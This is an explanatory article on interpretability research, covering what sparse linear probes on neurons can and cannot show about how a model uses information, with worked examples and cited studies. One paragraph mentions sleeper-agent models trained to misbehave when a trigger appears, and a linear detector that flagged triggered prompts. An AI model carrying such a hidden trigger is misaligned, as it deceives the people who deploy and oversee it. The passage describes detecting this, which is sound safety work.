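# What a successful sparse probe shows about how a model works

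## Sparse probes and the claims drawn from them

A sparse probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a neural network's input, such as the language of a text or whether a review is favourable, from a handful of the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, use sparse probes to search models with hundreds of thousands of neurons for the few that respond to a given property. A probe's success alone is far from enough to show that the network represents the property in those few neurons and uses them to produce its output. How much it does show depends on how the researchers chose the neurons, whether other neurons would have predicted the property as well, and what happens to the network's output when someone changes the chosen ones.

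### The sentiment neuron

The best-known early case is OpenAI's *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte of text, roughly one character, without labels marking which reviews were favourable. The model was a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one step at a time and carries a running state forward. Its state held 4,096 numbers, called units.

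After training, the team ran labelled reviews through the model, recorded its state at the end of each one, and fitted a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) to separate favourable from unfavourable reviews. The fit included a penalty that pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero. OpenAI's public account of the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), reports that the fitted classifier used surprisingly few units, and that the team traced this to a single unit that predicted sentiment almost by itself. A threshold on that unit classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier with access to all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took the small gap to suggest that this one unit held nearly everything the model retained about sentiment.

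They also held the unit at +1 or −1 at every step while the model generated new reviews. At +1 the model produced praise, and at −1 it produced mostly complaints, although some of the negative reviews contained cheerful sentences. The team suggested that the training data might explain this, since it had over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. OpenAI described the unit as a "direct dial" for sentiment. The published evidence is ten samples with no measured success rate, so it shows an effect but not its size. Still, unlike the classification scores, it shows that changing the unit changed what the model wrote.

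Two years later Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, went back to the same model. They trained logistic regressions on all the units, on all but the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone, using four collections of reviews: the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes (MR), customer reviews of products (CR) and IMDB. The accuracies, in per cent, were these:

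| Units given to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All but the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the sentiment unit lowered the classifier's score by at most 0.7 points, and on SST the classifier did very slightly better without it. Donnelly and Roegiest then trained a classifier on 100 randomly chosen units and repeated this 1,000 times. Most of these classifiers outperformed the sentiment unit, whose score fell in the lower tail of the results. They also found other single units that performed about as well as the sentiment unit.

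A hundred units have an advantage over one. But a hundred is under 3% of the state, and a random sample that small could not do this well unless information about sentiment were spread widely through the model. The original scores did not rule this out, because if many units carry much the same information, adding the other 4,095 to a good one will gain very little, as Radford and colleagues observed.

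Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the sentiment unit only from the outside classifier's inputs. The language model still ran with the unit intact, and nobody checked whether removing the unit would change the text the model generated. The re-analysis therefore weakened the claim that sentiment information is concentrated in one place, but it did not test whether the model uses the unit when it writes.

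### Neurons, activations and linear probes

Most later work concerns transformers, the architecture used in current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the stream as a shared communication channel. At any depth, the stream equals the token's initial representation plus everything that earlier components have added.

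Two sorts of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between tokens. Feedforward layers, usually abbreviated MLP for multi-layer perceptron, work on each token separately, and they contain the neurons that sparse probes most often target. If $h$ is the residual stream at one token, an MLP layer computes

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,\gamma(h) + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + W_{\text{out}}\,a + b_{\text{out}}.$$

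Here $\gamma$ rescales the vector, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately and brings strongly negative values close to zero. Training sets the values of $W_{\text{in}}$, $W_{\text{out}}$ and the two $b$ terms. The entry $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, and row $j$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ determines what the neuron responds to. The neuron affects the rest of the model only by adding column $j$ of $W_{\text{out}}$, multiplied by $a_j$, to the stream.

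Sparse probing in roughly its present form comes from Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They probed for more than 100 properties in seven sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with between 12,288 and 524,288 MLP neurons. They preferred neurons to the entries of the residual stream because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, which gives a single neuron some chance of meaning something by itself. In contrast, one could rotate the coordinates of the residual stream, adjust the weights to match, and have essentially the same model. They checked this on two-word expressions such as "social security" and found that the best 50 neurons in a layer predicted the expressions better than the best 50 directions from a random mixture of the neurons. Some researchers call any entry of a layer's output a neuron; "unit" covers both MLP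 neurons and these other entries.

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of activations and turns it into a prediction. For a yes-or-no property such as "this text is French",

$$\hat{p} = g(w \cdot a + b), \qquad g(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the estimated probability that the answer is yes. To fit it, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model, stores the activations, and adjusts only the probe's weights $w$ and offset $b$. The model stays frozen throughout. The researcher then scores the probe on examples held back from the fitting. A $k$-sparse probe is a linear probe in which at most $k$ entries of $w$ differ from zero. With $k = 1$ it amounts to a threshold on one neuron, which is the form the sentiment result took.

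### How a probe gets its units

Choosing which $k$ units the probe may use is the hard part. A layer of the smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons, and there are about 300 trillion ways to choose five of them. No known method finds the best subset efficiently in every case (the problem is NP-hard), so researchers mostly use approximate methods.

The cheapest shortcut scores each unit by how far its average activation differs between positive and negative examples:

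$$s_j = \left|\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} a_{ij} - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} a_{ij}\right|,$$

where $P$ and $N$ are the two sets of examples and $a_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $j$ on example $i$. The researcher keeps the $k$ units with the highest scores. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, extended the idea to properties with several values, such as grammatical gender or number, by summing the differences over all pairs of values. The method requires only averaging and sorting. Its drawback is that it judges every unit in isolation, so the top five may be five near-copies of one signal, and a unit with generally large activations can outrank a quieter one that separates the classes more cleanly.

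L1-penalised logistic regression considers the units together. With labels $y_i$ equal to +1 or −1, it minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot a_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \sum_{j} |w_j|.$$

The first sum is small when the probe assigns high probability to the correct labels. The second grows with the absolute size of each weight at a constant rate $\lambda$, so a unit gets a nonzero weight only if a small weight on it would reduce the first sum by more than it increases the second. Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer units. OpenAI found the sentiment neuron using this penalty. *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models* (2022) notes that the penalty also shrinks the remaining weights, which biases them. Gurnee and colleagues avoid this by using the penalised fit only to rank the units and then training a new probe on the top $k$. The choice among strongly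 correlated units can also be unstable.

Exact search limits the number of nonzero weights directly, rather than penalising the size of the weights as a proxy. It minimises the classification loss subject to $\|w\|_0 \le k$, where $\|w\|_0$ counts the nonzero weights. Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse Classification*, showed how to solve this without trying every subset. They add a mild penalty on squared weights and write $c(s)$ for the lowest loss achievable with a selection $s$ of units. They prove that $c$ is convex, so its slope at one selection gives a lower bound on the loss at every other selection. The algorithm evaluates a selection, records the bound, moves to the selection that looks most promising given the bounds so far, and stops when no remaining selection could beat the best one found.

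On synthetic data with a known set of relevant features, this procedure recovered exactly that set when given enough examples, while the L1 method found the relevant features but kept adding irrelevant ones. On gene-expression data from 1,145 lung-cancer patients, Bertsimas and colleagues found that exact sparse logistic regression used 50 genes and the L1 method used 171, with similar accuracy. The synthetic result depends on there being a true set of features to recover, and nobody knows in advance whether a language model has one.

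Gurnee and colleagues compared these methods on their Pythia data. They scored the probes by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's yes answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). The figures below are averages over models and properties, taken at the best-scoring layer:

| How the units were picked | F1, 1 unit | F1, 5 units | F1, 8 units | Seconds |
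|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference in class means | 0.832 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| L1-penalised regression | 0.818 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The three deliberate methods perform almost equally well, and the crudest does only slightly worse. The "exact" method is also exact only within limits. To keep the computation manageable, Gurnee and colleagues searched only the 50 units with the largest difference in means and stopped the search after 60 seconds, a limit it often reached at larger $k$. Even a completed search proves only that no other choice among those 50 would have classified the examples better, and it doesn't show which units the model relies on.

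A probe that always answered yes would score between about 0.2 and 0.67 on these datasets, depending on the share of positive examples, so part of the 0.573 in the random row requires no information from the units. The rise to 0.755 with eight random units is harder to explain this way, and Gurnee and colleagues note that random neurons hold substantial information about the properties. A high score for a selected set therefore means little without an unselected set's score for comparison.

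### Two meanings of "sufficient"

Writers on interpretability often call a small set of units sufficient for a property, and they can mean either of two things.

Probe sufficiency means that the units are enough for an outside classifier to predict the property. The sentiment unit's 92.30% accuracy is evidence of probe sufficiency. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections proposed as the mechanism for a behaviour, and circuit sufficiency means that this subset still reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the model is disabled. To show circuit sufficiency for the sentiment unit, an experimenter would have to disable the other 4,095 units and find that the model still continued a glowing review in a glowing tone. Neither Radford and colleagues nor Donnelly and Roegiest ran this experiment, and the model would very likely fail it with so many units disabled.

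In the steering demonstration, changing this one unit shifted the output while every other unit ran normally. This shows that the unit has a causal influence within an otherwise intact model, but it doesn't show either kind of sufficiency.

The formulas show why neither kind of sufficiency implies the other. A probe multiplies the activations by weights $w$ that the researcher fitted to labelled examples. The model multiplies the same activations by $W_{\text{out}}$ and the weights of every later layer, which training fixed before the probe existed. The two sets of weights need not be related. A visitor can tell from a wall thermometer whether the heating is on, even if the thermometer isn't connected to the boiler. Barez and colleagues point out that a network's representation can likewise hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step reads. Conversely, a circuit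 of several hundred units might reproduce a behaviour perfectly even though no five of them let a probe predict anything.

A part of a model is necessary for a behaviour if disabling it damages the behaviour. A part can be sufficient without being necessary when the model can also produce the behaviour another way.

### Five claims

A report that "a sparse probe found the neurons for X" can carry any of five claims:

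1. Decoding: a classifier can predict the property from these units.
2. Representation: the prediction succeeds because the model represents the property, and not because of the probe's own capacity or a quirk of the dataset.
3. Localization: these units are special, and many other sets of the same size would not do equally well.
4. Use: the model's output depends on these units, in a way specific to the property.
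5. Mechanism: the model computes through these units in the way the researcher describes, and does so on new inputs too.

Decoding requires only a good score on held-out examples, and for some purposes that is enough. Barez and colleagues discuss a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agent" models, which were deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A linear detector, not a sparse one, distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Such a detector can warn of misbehaviour at the right moment even if nobody knows how the misbehaviour arises.

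The choice of examples can undermine claims about representation. If the positive examples are names of politicians and the negative ones are random words, a neuron that responds to any person's name will score well. Gurnee and colleagues found a subtler case in a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 above 0.95. When they counted its activations over whole documents, titles accounted for less than half of them. The rest were section headings, which had been too rare among the randomly sampled negative examples to affect the score. The sentiment model had a similar weakness. When Donnelly and Roegiest appended the word "Wonderful" to every SST test sentence, the accuracy of the classifier on all 4,096 units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. The closing words of ordinary reviews usually agree with the verdict, and the classifier had relied heavily on them.

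Showing that information is localized in particular units requires comparing them with other sets of units, as Donnelly and Roegiest did, and preferably with sets of equal size. The probe's selection of units is not enough to show this, because a search for the sparsest classifier may, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, leave out important neurons that duplicate ones it already has.

Only an intervention in the running model can establish that the model uses the information a probe finds. The usual intervention is ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. Gurnee and colleagues set one French-detecting neuron to zero in the smallest Pythia model, and the model's prediction error (its loss) on French text rose by 8% on average, with other languages nearly unaffected. In the largest model, ablating a comparable neuron in the same way raised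 the loss by 0.2%. They also ablated neurons that tracked facts about people, such as gender and occupation. Ablating these one at a time had very little effect on the model's answers about the same facts. Either the model had computed the fact earlier and these neurons only responded to it, or other neurons compensated for the ablated one. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

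The more recent *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests whether a model uses the information that a probe decodes. It breaks down a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned components. Some of the features that weighed heavily in the probe also mattered to the model's answers, and removing them flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe had picked up some features the model relies on and many it does not, and its weights alone did not show which features the model used.

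A claim about mechanism requires the most, because it must explain what sets the units, what reads them, and what the model will do on inputs nobody has tried. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that their language and code neurons play a role in disambiguation. For instance, "return" is a keyword in many programming languages, and one neuron activates on it only in code written in Go. The disambiguation hypothesis is reasonable, but a rise in loss after ablation is consistent with several other hypotheses too.

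The five claims do not form a sequence in which each requires the one before it. A model may use one set of units even though many other sets carry the same information, so use does not imply localization. If two units carry identical signals and either is enough, ablating one changes nothing, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the model ignores it. A model can also use information that probes decode poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of the tokens covering the objects with ones from another image changed the answer, although probes there could recover little of the count. In the final layer, probes read the count easily from those tokens, but the same kind of swap no longer affected the answer.

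## Why units that decode a property may not be the ones the model uses

Fitting a probe requires only activations and labels, not the model's output. A sparse probe therefore selects the units that best predict the label in the dataset, whether or not the model uses them. Examples small enough to work out by hand show most clearly how much these units can differ from the ones the model uses.

### A copy that the output does not depend on

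Suppose that a property $z$ equals +1 or −1 equally often, and that two units carry it with independent, normally distributed noise:

$$A = z + 0.5\,\varepsilon_A, \qquad B = z + 0.25\,\varepsilon_B,$$

where both $\varepsilon$ terms have a standard deviation of 1. The model answers "+1" whenever $A$ is above zero. Nothing later in the model reads $B$.

A threshold at zero on $A$ misclassifies an input when the noise goes more than two standard deviations in the wrong direction, so it is right 97.7% of the time. On $B$, the noise must go more than four standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens about three times in 100,000. An exact search for the best single unit therefore returns $B$. If the probe may use both units, the best weights are inversely proportional to the noise variances, so $B$ gets four times the weight of $A$. The difference in class means is 2 for both units,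 so if units were ranked by that difference, sampling error would determine which came first.

Setting $B$ to zero changes none of the model's answers. Setting $A$ to zero makes the model give the same answer every time, which is right half the time.

The model is wrong on 2.3% of inputs, and $B$ is right on nearly all of these. No part of the model could have used $B$'s answer. But a researcher who probed only the model's errors would find the correct answer inside it almost every time, and might conclude that the model "knew" the answer and failed to output it.

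Fitting the probe to the model's answers instead of the true labels would help here, because $A$ predicts all of those answers and $B$ predicts only 97.7% of them. But this would not work if another unit duplicated $A$.

### Units that carry the same signal

Let $A'$ be an exact copy of $A$, and suppose a good probe needs a total weight of 2 on the signal they share. It can put weights of (2, 0), (1, 1), or (0.5, 1.5) on the two units. All of these give identical predictions, and the L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute weights, is 2 in each case. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proved that when two predictors are identical, L1-penalised regression has no unique solution, and any split of the weight between them is equally good. Their proof is for linear regression, but the argument also holds for logistic probes because the loss depends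 only on the weighted sum.

Real units are rarely exact copies, and among near-copies, chance variation in the sample determines which one the L1 penalty keeps. Zou and Hastie built an example with six predictors, three of them noisy versions of one hidden variable and three of another. The response depended ten times more heavily on the first variable. The L1 weights were unstable as the penalty changed, and they did not show that the predictors came in groups. In a larger simulation, 15 of 40 predictors mattered, in three groups of five near-copies. The L1 method kept a median of 11 predictors, so in a typical run it dropped at least four that mattered.

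Their remedy, the elastic net, adds a penalty on squared weights. In the example above, the squares sum to 4 for (2, 0), 2.5 for (0.5, 1.5) and 2 for (1, 1), so the penalty favors the equal split and duplicates enter the probe together. In the larger simulation, the elastic net kept a median of 16 predictors and its predictions were more accurate. A strict limit of $k$ units discourages including duplicates, because each one takes a place that could go to a unit with new information. For sparse probes, Gurnee and colleagues suggest iterative pruning, which means removing the selected neurons and probing again until the remaining ones no longer predict the property.

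Both remedies give a fuller list of the units that carry the signal. They can't show which of them the model reads. If $A$ and $A'$ have the same activation on every input, no method that looks only at activations and labels can tell them apart, even if $A$ has large outgoing weights and those of $A'$ are all zero. One has to look at the outgoing weights or intervene. (A search through thousands of units will also turn up some that fit the labels by chance, which is a separate problem.)

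Layers can duplicate one another in the same way, because information that one layer writes to the residual stream usually remains readable in later ones. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a clear case in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text. A probe using all 4,096 entries of the hidden state was at its ceiling in every layer, but intervening along a single direction had its largest effect at layer 5. A probe restricted to that direction located the effect better, with accuracy peaking at layer 5, but it was also informative across layers 0 to 15 and would not have singled out layer 5 without the intervention. In another model, BAGEL, the probe pointed to particular layers, but intervening along the single direction had no effect.

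### Units that cancel noise

A probe can also give a large weight to a unit that contains no information about the property at all. Let

$$A = z + n, \qquad B = n,$$

where $n$ is noise with a standard deviation of 2, unrelated to $z$. A threshold on $A$ alone is right 69% of the time, and a threshold on $B$ is no better than a coin toss. But $A - B = z$, so a probe with weights (1, −1) is right every time. An exact search for the best two units would choose this pair over any pair that predicted $z$ less than perfectly, and it would weight the two equally.

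Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, used this example to warn brain researchers against the common practice of reading classifier weights as maps of where a mental process takes place. In their version, $n$ might be a heartbeat that two sensors pick up, only one of which also records the brain signal. They also gave a case in which two classes differ by 3 in the mean of channel 1 and not at all in channel 2, but the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The optimal classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Adding twice channel 2 to channel 1 cancels over half of channel 1's noise variance and raises the correlation between the classifier's score and the class from 0.83 to 0.92.

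For a linear probe with output $\hat{s} = w \cdot x$, Haufe and colleagues showed how to recover where the signal appears. Instead of the weight on channel $j$, one reports

$$a_j \propto \mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \hat{s}),$$

the covariance of that channel with the probe's output. For the pair above, $\hat{s} = z$, so $A$ gets 1 and $B$ gets 0. The team tested this on 100 simulated recordings with 64 channels, in which a distractor was much stronger than the signal. The L1-penalised weights correlated with the signal's true layout at only 0.65. That was better than the 0.44 for unpenalised weights and worse than the 0.76 for weights with a squared penalty. After the transformation, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99 for all three methods. Making the weights sparse had not made them interpretable. Nor would repeating the experiment have exposed the error, since the classifiers put large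 weights on one corner of the sensor grid that contained no signal, and did so consistently from one simulation to the next.

The crudest way of choosing units, ranking them by the difference in class means, has an advantage here. With equally many positive and negative examples, that difference is proportional to the covariance between a unit and the label, so the noise-cancelling $B$ scores zero. Gurnee and colleagues used this ranking to narrow the candidates before running their exact search, which should keep most units that only cancel noise out of their probes. Excluding such units lowers accuracy, and in the example a probe without $B$ can't exceed 69%.

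However, the corrected values don't show what the model uses either, because a unit can be necessary for a behaviour without representing the property that the behaviour depends on. Suppose the model itself computes $A - B$ and answers according to the sign. Then $B$ carries no information about $z$ and its covariance with the probe's output is zero, but setting $B$ to zero cuts the model's accuracy from 100% to 69%.

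*Beyond Decodability* (2026) studies speech models with an "encoding probe", which tries to reconstruct the activations from known properties and measures how much each property contributes. An ordinary probe works in the other direction, predicting a property from the activations. In the top layers of a model tuned to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still decode phonetic information, but phonetic features accounted for a negligible share of the variation in the activations. The same held for speaker identity in a model tuned for speech recognition. A small share is a reason to doubt that a property dominates a layer, but the model may still use the property, because later weights can amplify a small signal.

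In *Decodability is Not Causality*, a truth probe's weights were only a weak guide to which features a language model used to answer true or false. Of the 100 sparse-autoencoder features most closely aligned with the probe's weights, 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Removing the 16 features most aligned with the weights flipped 6.1% of the model's answers. Removing 16 features chosen by combining the weights with how strongly each feature was active flipped 17.6%.

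### Properties that occur together in the data

In the cases so far, the label was correct but the model may not have used the unit. A probe can also lead researchers to mislabel a unit that the model does use.

Gurnee and colleagues discuss a search for neurons that respond to politicians. If the dataset contains 500 politicians' names and 500 other people's names, a neuron that responds to all political content activates on every politician and nobody else, so its F1 is 1. If the researcher adds 500 political phrases that name nobody, such as "The Democratic Party", as negative examples, the neuron activates on those too. Its precision falls from 100% to 50%, and its F1 falls to 0.67. Using random words as negatives would not rule out a neuron that responds to any person's name. Each set of negatives rules out only some explanations, so the researcher has to think of the alternatives beforehand.

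Ablation doesn't automatically show which property a neuron represents. Removing a general politics neuron would harm the model's predictions about politicians, just as removing a politician neuron would. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to measure the damage on political text that doesn't mention politicians, which requires having already considered that the neuron might respond to politics in general.

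A neuron with high recall but low precision for a label may respond to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things, while one with high precision but low recall may respond to something narrower. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the largest model they probed, with 6.9 billion parameters, that activated on all passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles used to modify nouns. Another activated on most verbs except passive ones. Neither category has an everyday name, and a probe can only test categories that somebody has labelled.

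They also found neurons that seemed to pick out athletes in particular sports, but averaging each neuron's activation over every token in the vocabulary showed that most responded to anything connected with their sport. The "hockey" neuron seemed to respond to Canada. Long passages can also make a neuron's role ambiguous, because if the researcher averages its activations over the whole passage before fitting the probe, a neuron for French nouns and a neuron for French verbs will both look like neurons for French.

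### One feature across several units, or several features together

When one unit predicts a property poorly and three predict it well, a natural interpretation is that the model has spread one feature over three units. Models do seem to do this. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a combination of units that also take part in other combinations. Each unit is then polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things.

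In a Pythia model with about a billion parameters, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that activated on "social security" and mostly stayed quiet when only one of its words appeared. Each also activated on many unrelated inputs, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed. They would not have found a pattern like this by looking at each neuron's strongest activations. One neuron in the smallest model responded to several unrelated kinds of input, but 16 of its top 20 activations over 10 billion tokens fell on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe".

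But a model might also combine several separate features, each with its own unit. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player. Suppose three units indicate whether a person is living, is female and plays soccer, and all eight combinations are equally common in the dataset, so one person in eight is a positive example. A probe that uses only one of the units finds every positive, but only a quarter of the people it identifies are positives, so its F1 is 0.40. Using two units raises the F1 to 0.67, and using all three raises it to 1.

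The dataset could instead contain eight equally common, unrelated expressions in place of the people, each activating a different combination of the three units, with "social security" activating all three. No unit would then represent anything in particular, but the table of activations and labels would be the same as before, so a probe would again return 0.40, 0.67 and 1. Even a better probe could not distinguish the two cases from the same data. That would take evidence from outside the dataset, such as whether the supposed "female" unit also activates for dead women who were not athletes.

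The ambiguity is easier to resolve when the property is a union. If "athlete" is a union of several sports, each athlete should activate only one sport's neuron, whereas under superposition several would activate together. Gurnee and colleagues recommend checking for this, but note that the check doesn't work for intersections such as "soccer player". A larger model may also need more neurons to predict a property because each neuron is more specific. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting online.

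### A correct answer in the activations and a wrong one in the output

Something similar to the unread copy in the first example happens in real models. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) studied "procedural hallucinations", in which a model gives a wrong answer although the prompt states the right one. In one task, the prompt assigns "apple" to a first key and "banana" to a second, with filler text after each, and asks for the value of the first key. The filler repeats the competing word, "banana", 12 times. In a harder task, the prompt assigns several values in turn to a single key and asks for the first.

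The team trained a linear probe to predict the correct word from the residual stream at the point where the model was about to answer. They fitted it on half of 800 trials per condition and scored it on the held-out trials where the model had chosen a wrong word from the list of about 50 candidates. Guessing would give about 0.02. The results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, were these:

| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy, all trials | Probe on errors, middle layer | Probe on errors, final layer |
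|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 0.200 | 0.083 | 0.739 |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.000 | 0.029 | 0.390 |
| One key, reassigned | 256 | 0.069 | 0.040 | 0.354 |
| One key, reassigned | 512 | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.124 |

The 0.739 is strong evidence that the correct word was still available when the model gave a wrong one. After the final layer, the model only rescales the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix. The probe's linear weights and the model's own were therefore extracting different answers from nearly the same numbers.

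The probe read the whole residual stream, so its result isn't evidence about particular units. The result also doesn't prove that the model didn't use the information, which may have raised the correct word's score without lifting it above the competitor's. The probe's lower scores in the harder conditions are difficult to interpret because it was trained on about 400 trials for some 50 possible words, or around eight per word. A low score may therefore reflect a poorly trained probe as much as missing information.

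Karim and colleagues also used activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. They copied the output of one component at a time from prompts with random filler into prompts whose filler repeated the competing word. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B, copying the attention output at layer 33 recovered 18% of the lost margin between the correct word and its competitor. Copying the MLP output at layer 35 moved the margin 20% in the wrong direction. The team saw a similar split between late attention and late MLP layers in Gemma and Llama models, although it was less clear in Llama. These experiments show that the components affect the answer. But the team copied each component's entire output, so the results don't show whether the part from which the probe read the correct word is the part that affects the answer.

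Restating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen's score on the two-key task with 1,024 filler tokens from 0 to 399 out of 400. This is useful in practice, but it reveals little about what happened to the original copy of the answer, because it adds a new copy close to the question. Karim and colleagues designed two controls, one inserting irrelevant statements in the same format and the other inserting the wrong value, but reported no results for them.

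### Counting objects in images

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* reports mismatches in both directions within one network, a 12-layer vision transformer trained on artificial images of one to ten black shapes until it counted them perfectly. The transformer cuts each image into patches and processes each patch as a token. It computes its answer from a separate classification token, which belongs to no patch and collects information from the others. In the middle layers, the tokens covering the objects affected the answer, although probes decoded the count from them poorly. In the final layers, probes decoded the count from these tokens with over 90% accuracy, but the tokens did not affect the answer.

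They then made pairs of images, such as one with a square and a rectangle and another with only the square. In the middle layers, copying the square's token from the first image into the second changed the network's answer from 1 to 2. Since the square is in both images, its token must also have carried information about the rest of the first image.

In the final layers, the count can be decoded from the object tokens but doesn't affect the answer, largely because no computation after the last attention step uses those tokens. The classification token showed a similar mismatch earlier in the model. Probes decoded the count from it with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying it between images changed the answer only in the final layers.

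The network may still have used the count in the middle-layer classification token, despite the last of these results. Later layers were probably still writing to that token from the object tokens, which the researchers had not changed, and this could have overwritten whatever they copied in. The researchers offer a similar explanation, which they call preliminary.

The positive results also have limits. Copying a token replaces all 768 of its numbers at once, so a changed answer shows that something in the token matters, but not that it is the count. In one test, the researchers copied a rectangle's token from an image with three objects into an image with only the rectangle. The answer rose from 1 to 2 and never reached 3, which suggests that the token contained a partial or approximate signal. The probes used one randomly chosen object token per image, so they could have missed a count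 spread over several tokens. The researchers tested 20 image pairs on a single trained network.

### Matching brackets

Judging whether a model uses a decodable property would be easier if we knew beforehand which quantities its task requires. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open. Probes could decode how deeply nested a position was and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure. But in the harder versions of the task, removing the direction that encoded depth did not reduce the models' accuracy, even though the probe's estimates correlated with the true depth at 0.67. Removing the main directions for distance also had almost no effect, while removing the same number of random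 directions did substantial damage.

The models depended on one attention connection, from the closing bracket back to the matching opening bracket. Blocking it lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

The models had two layers with one attention head each, and the task depends on finding a single earlier token, which may favour a mechanism this concentrated. However, when Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys, the vectors that determine how much attention each token receives, they found that the depth and distance directions helped direct attention to the right bracket. The model therefore probably uses the decoded information, but at a step that removing it from the residual stream did not test.

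## Controls for what the probe itself contributes

A high score can also reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model represents. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, each word in a sentence is marked as a noun, a verb and so on, and most English words take the same tag nearly every time they occur. If a model's vectors encode which word is present, the probe can learn one tag per word from the labelled examples and score well, even if the model never represents parts of speech.

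### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve like this. They studied ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, on newspaper text with 45 part-of-speech tags. Their control task works as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the text. Linguists call these word types, and call each occurrence of one a token.
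2. Draw a random tag for each type, using the frequencies of the real tags. If "cat" draws the tag for past-tense verbs, every "cat" in the training and test text gets that tag.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}.$$

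The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and recalling its tag. It can do no better than chance on words that never appeared in training. The results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent, were these:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
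| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the small gain on real tags might come from the probe's greater capacity, and that probes with hundreds of hidden units were needlessly large. Shrinking the hidden layer limited the probe's ability to fit random tags, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real ones. Dropout, which disables random parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes but did not reliably help.

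They also found that comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer is closer to the model's input, so the identity of the input word may simply be easier to decode there.

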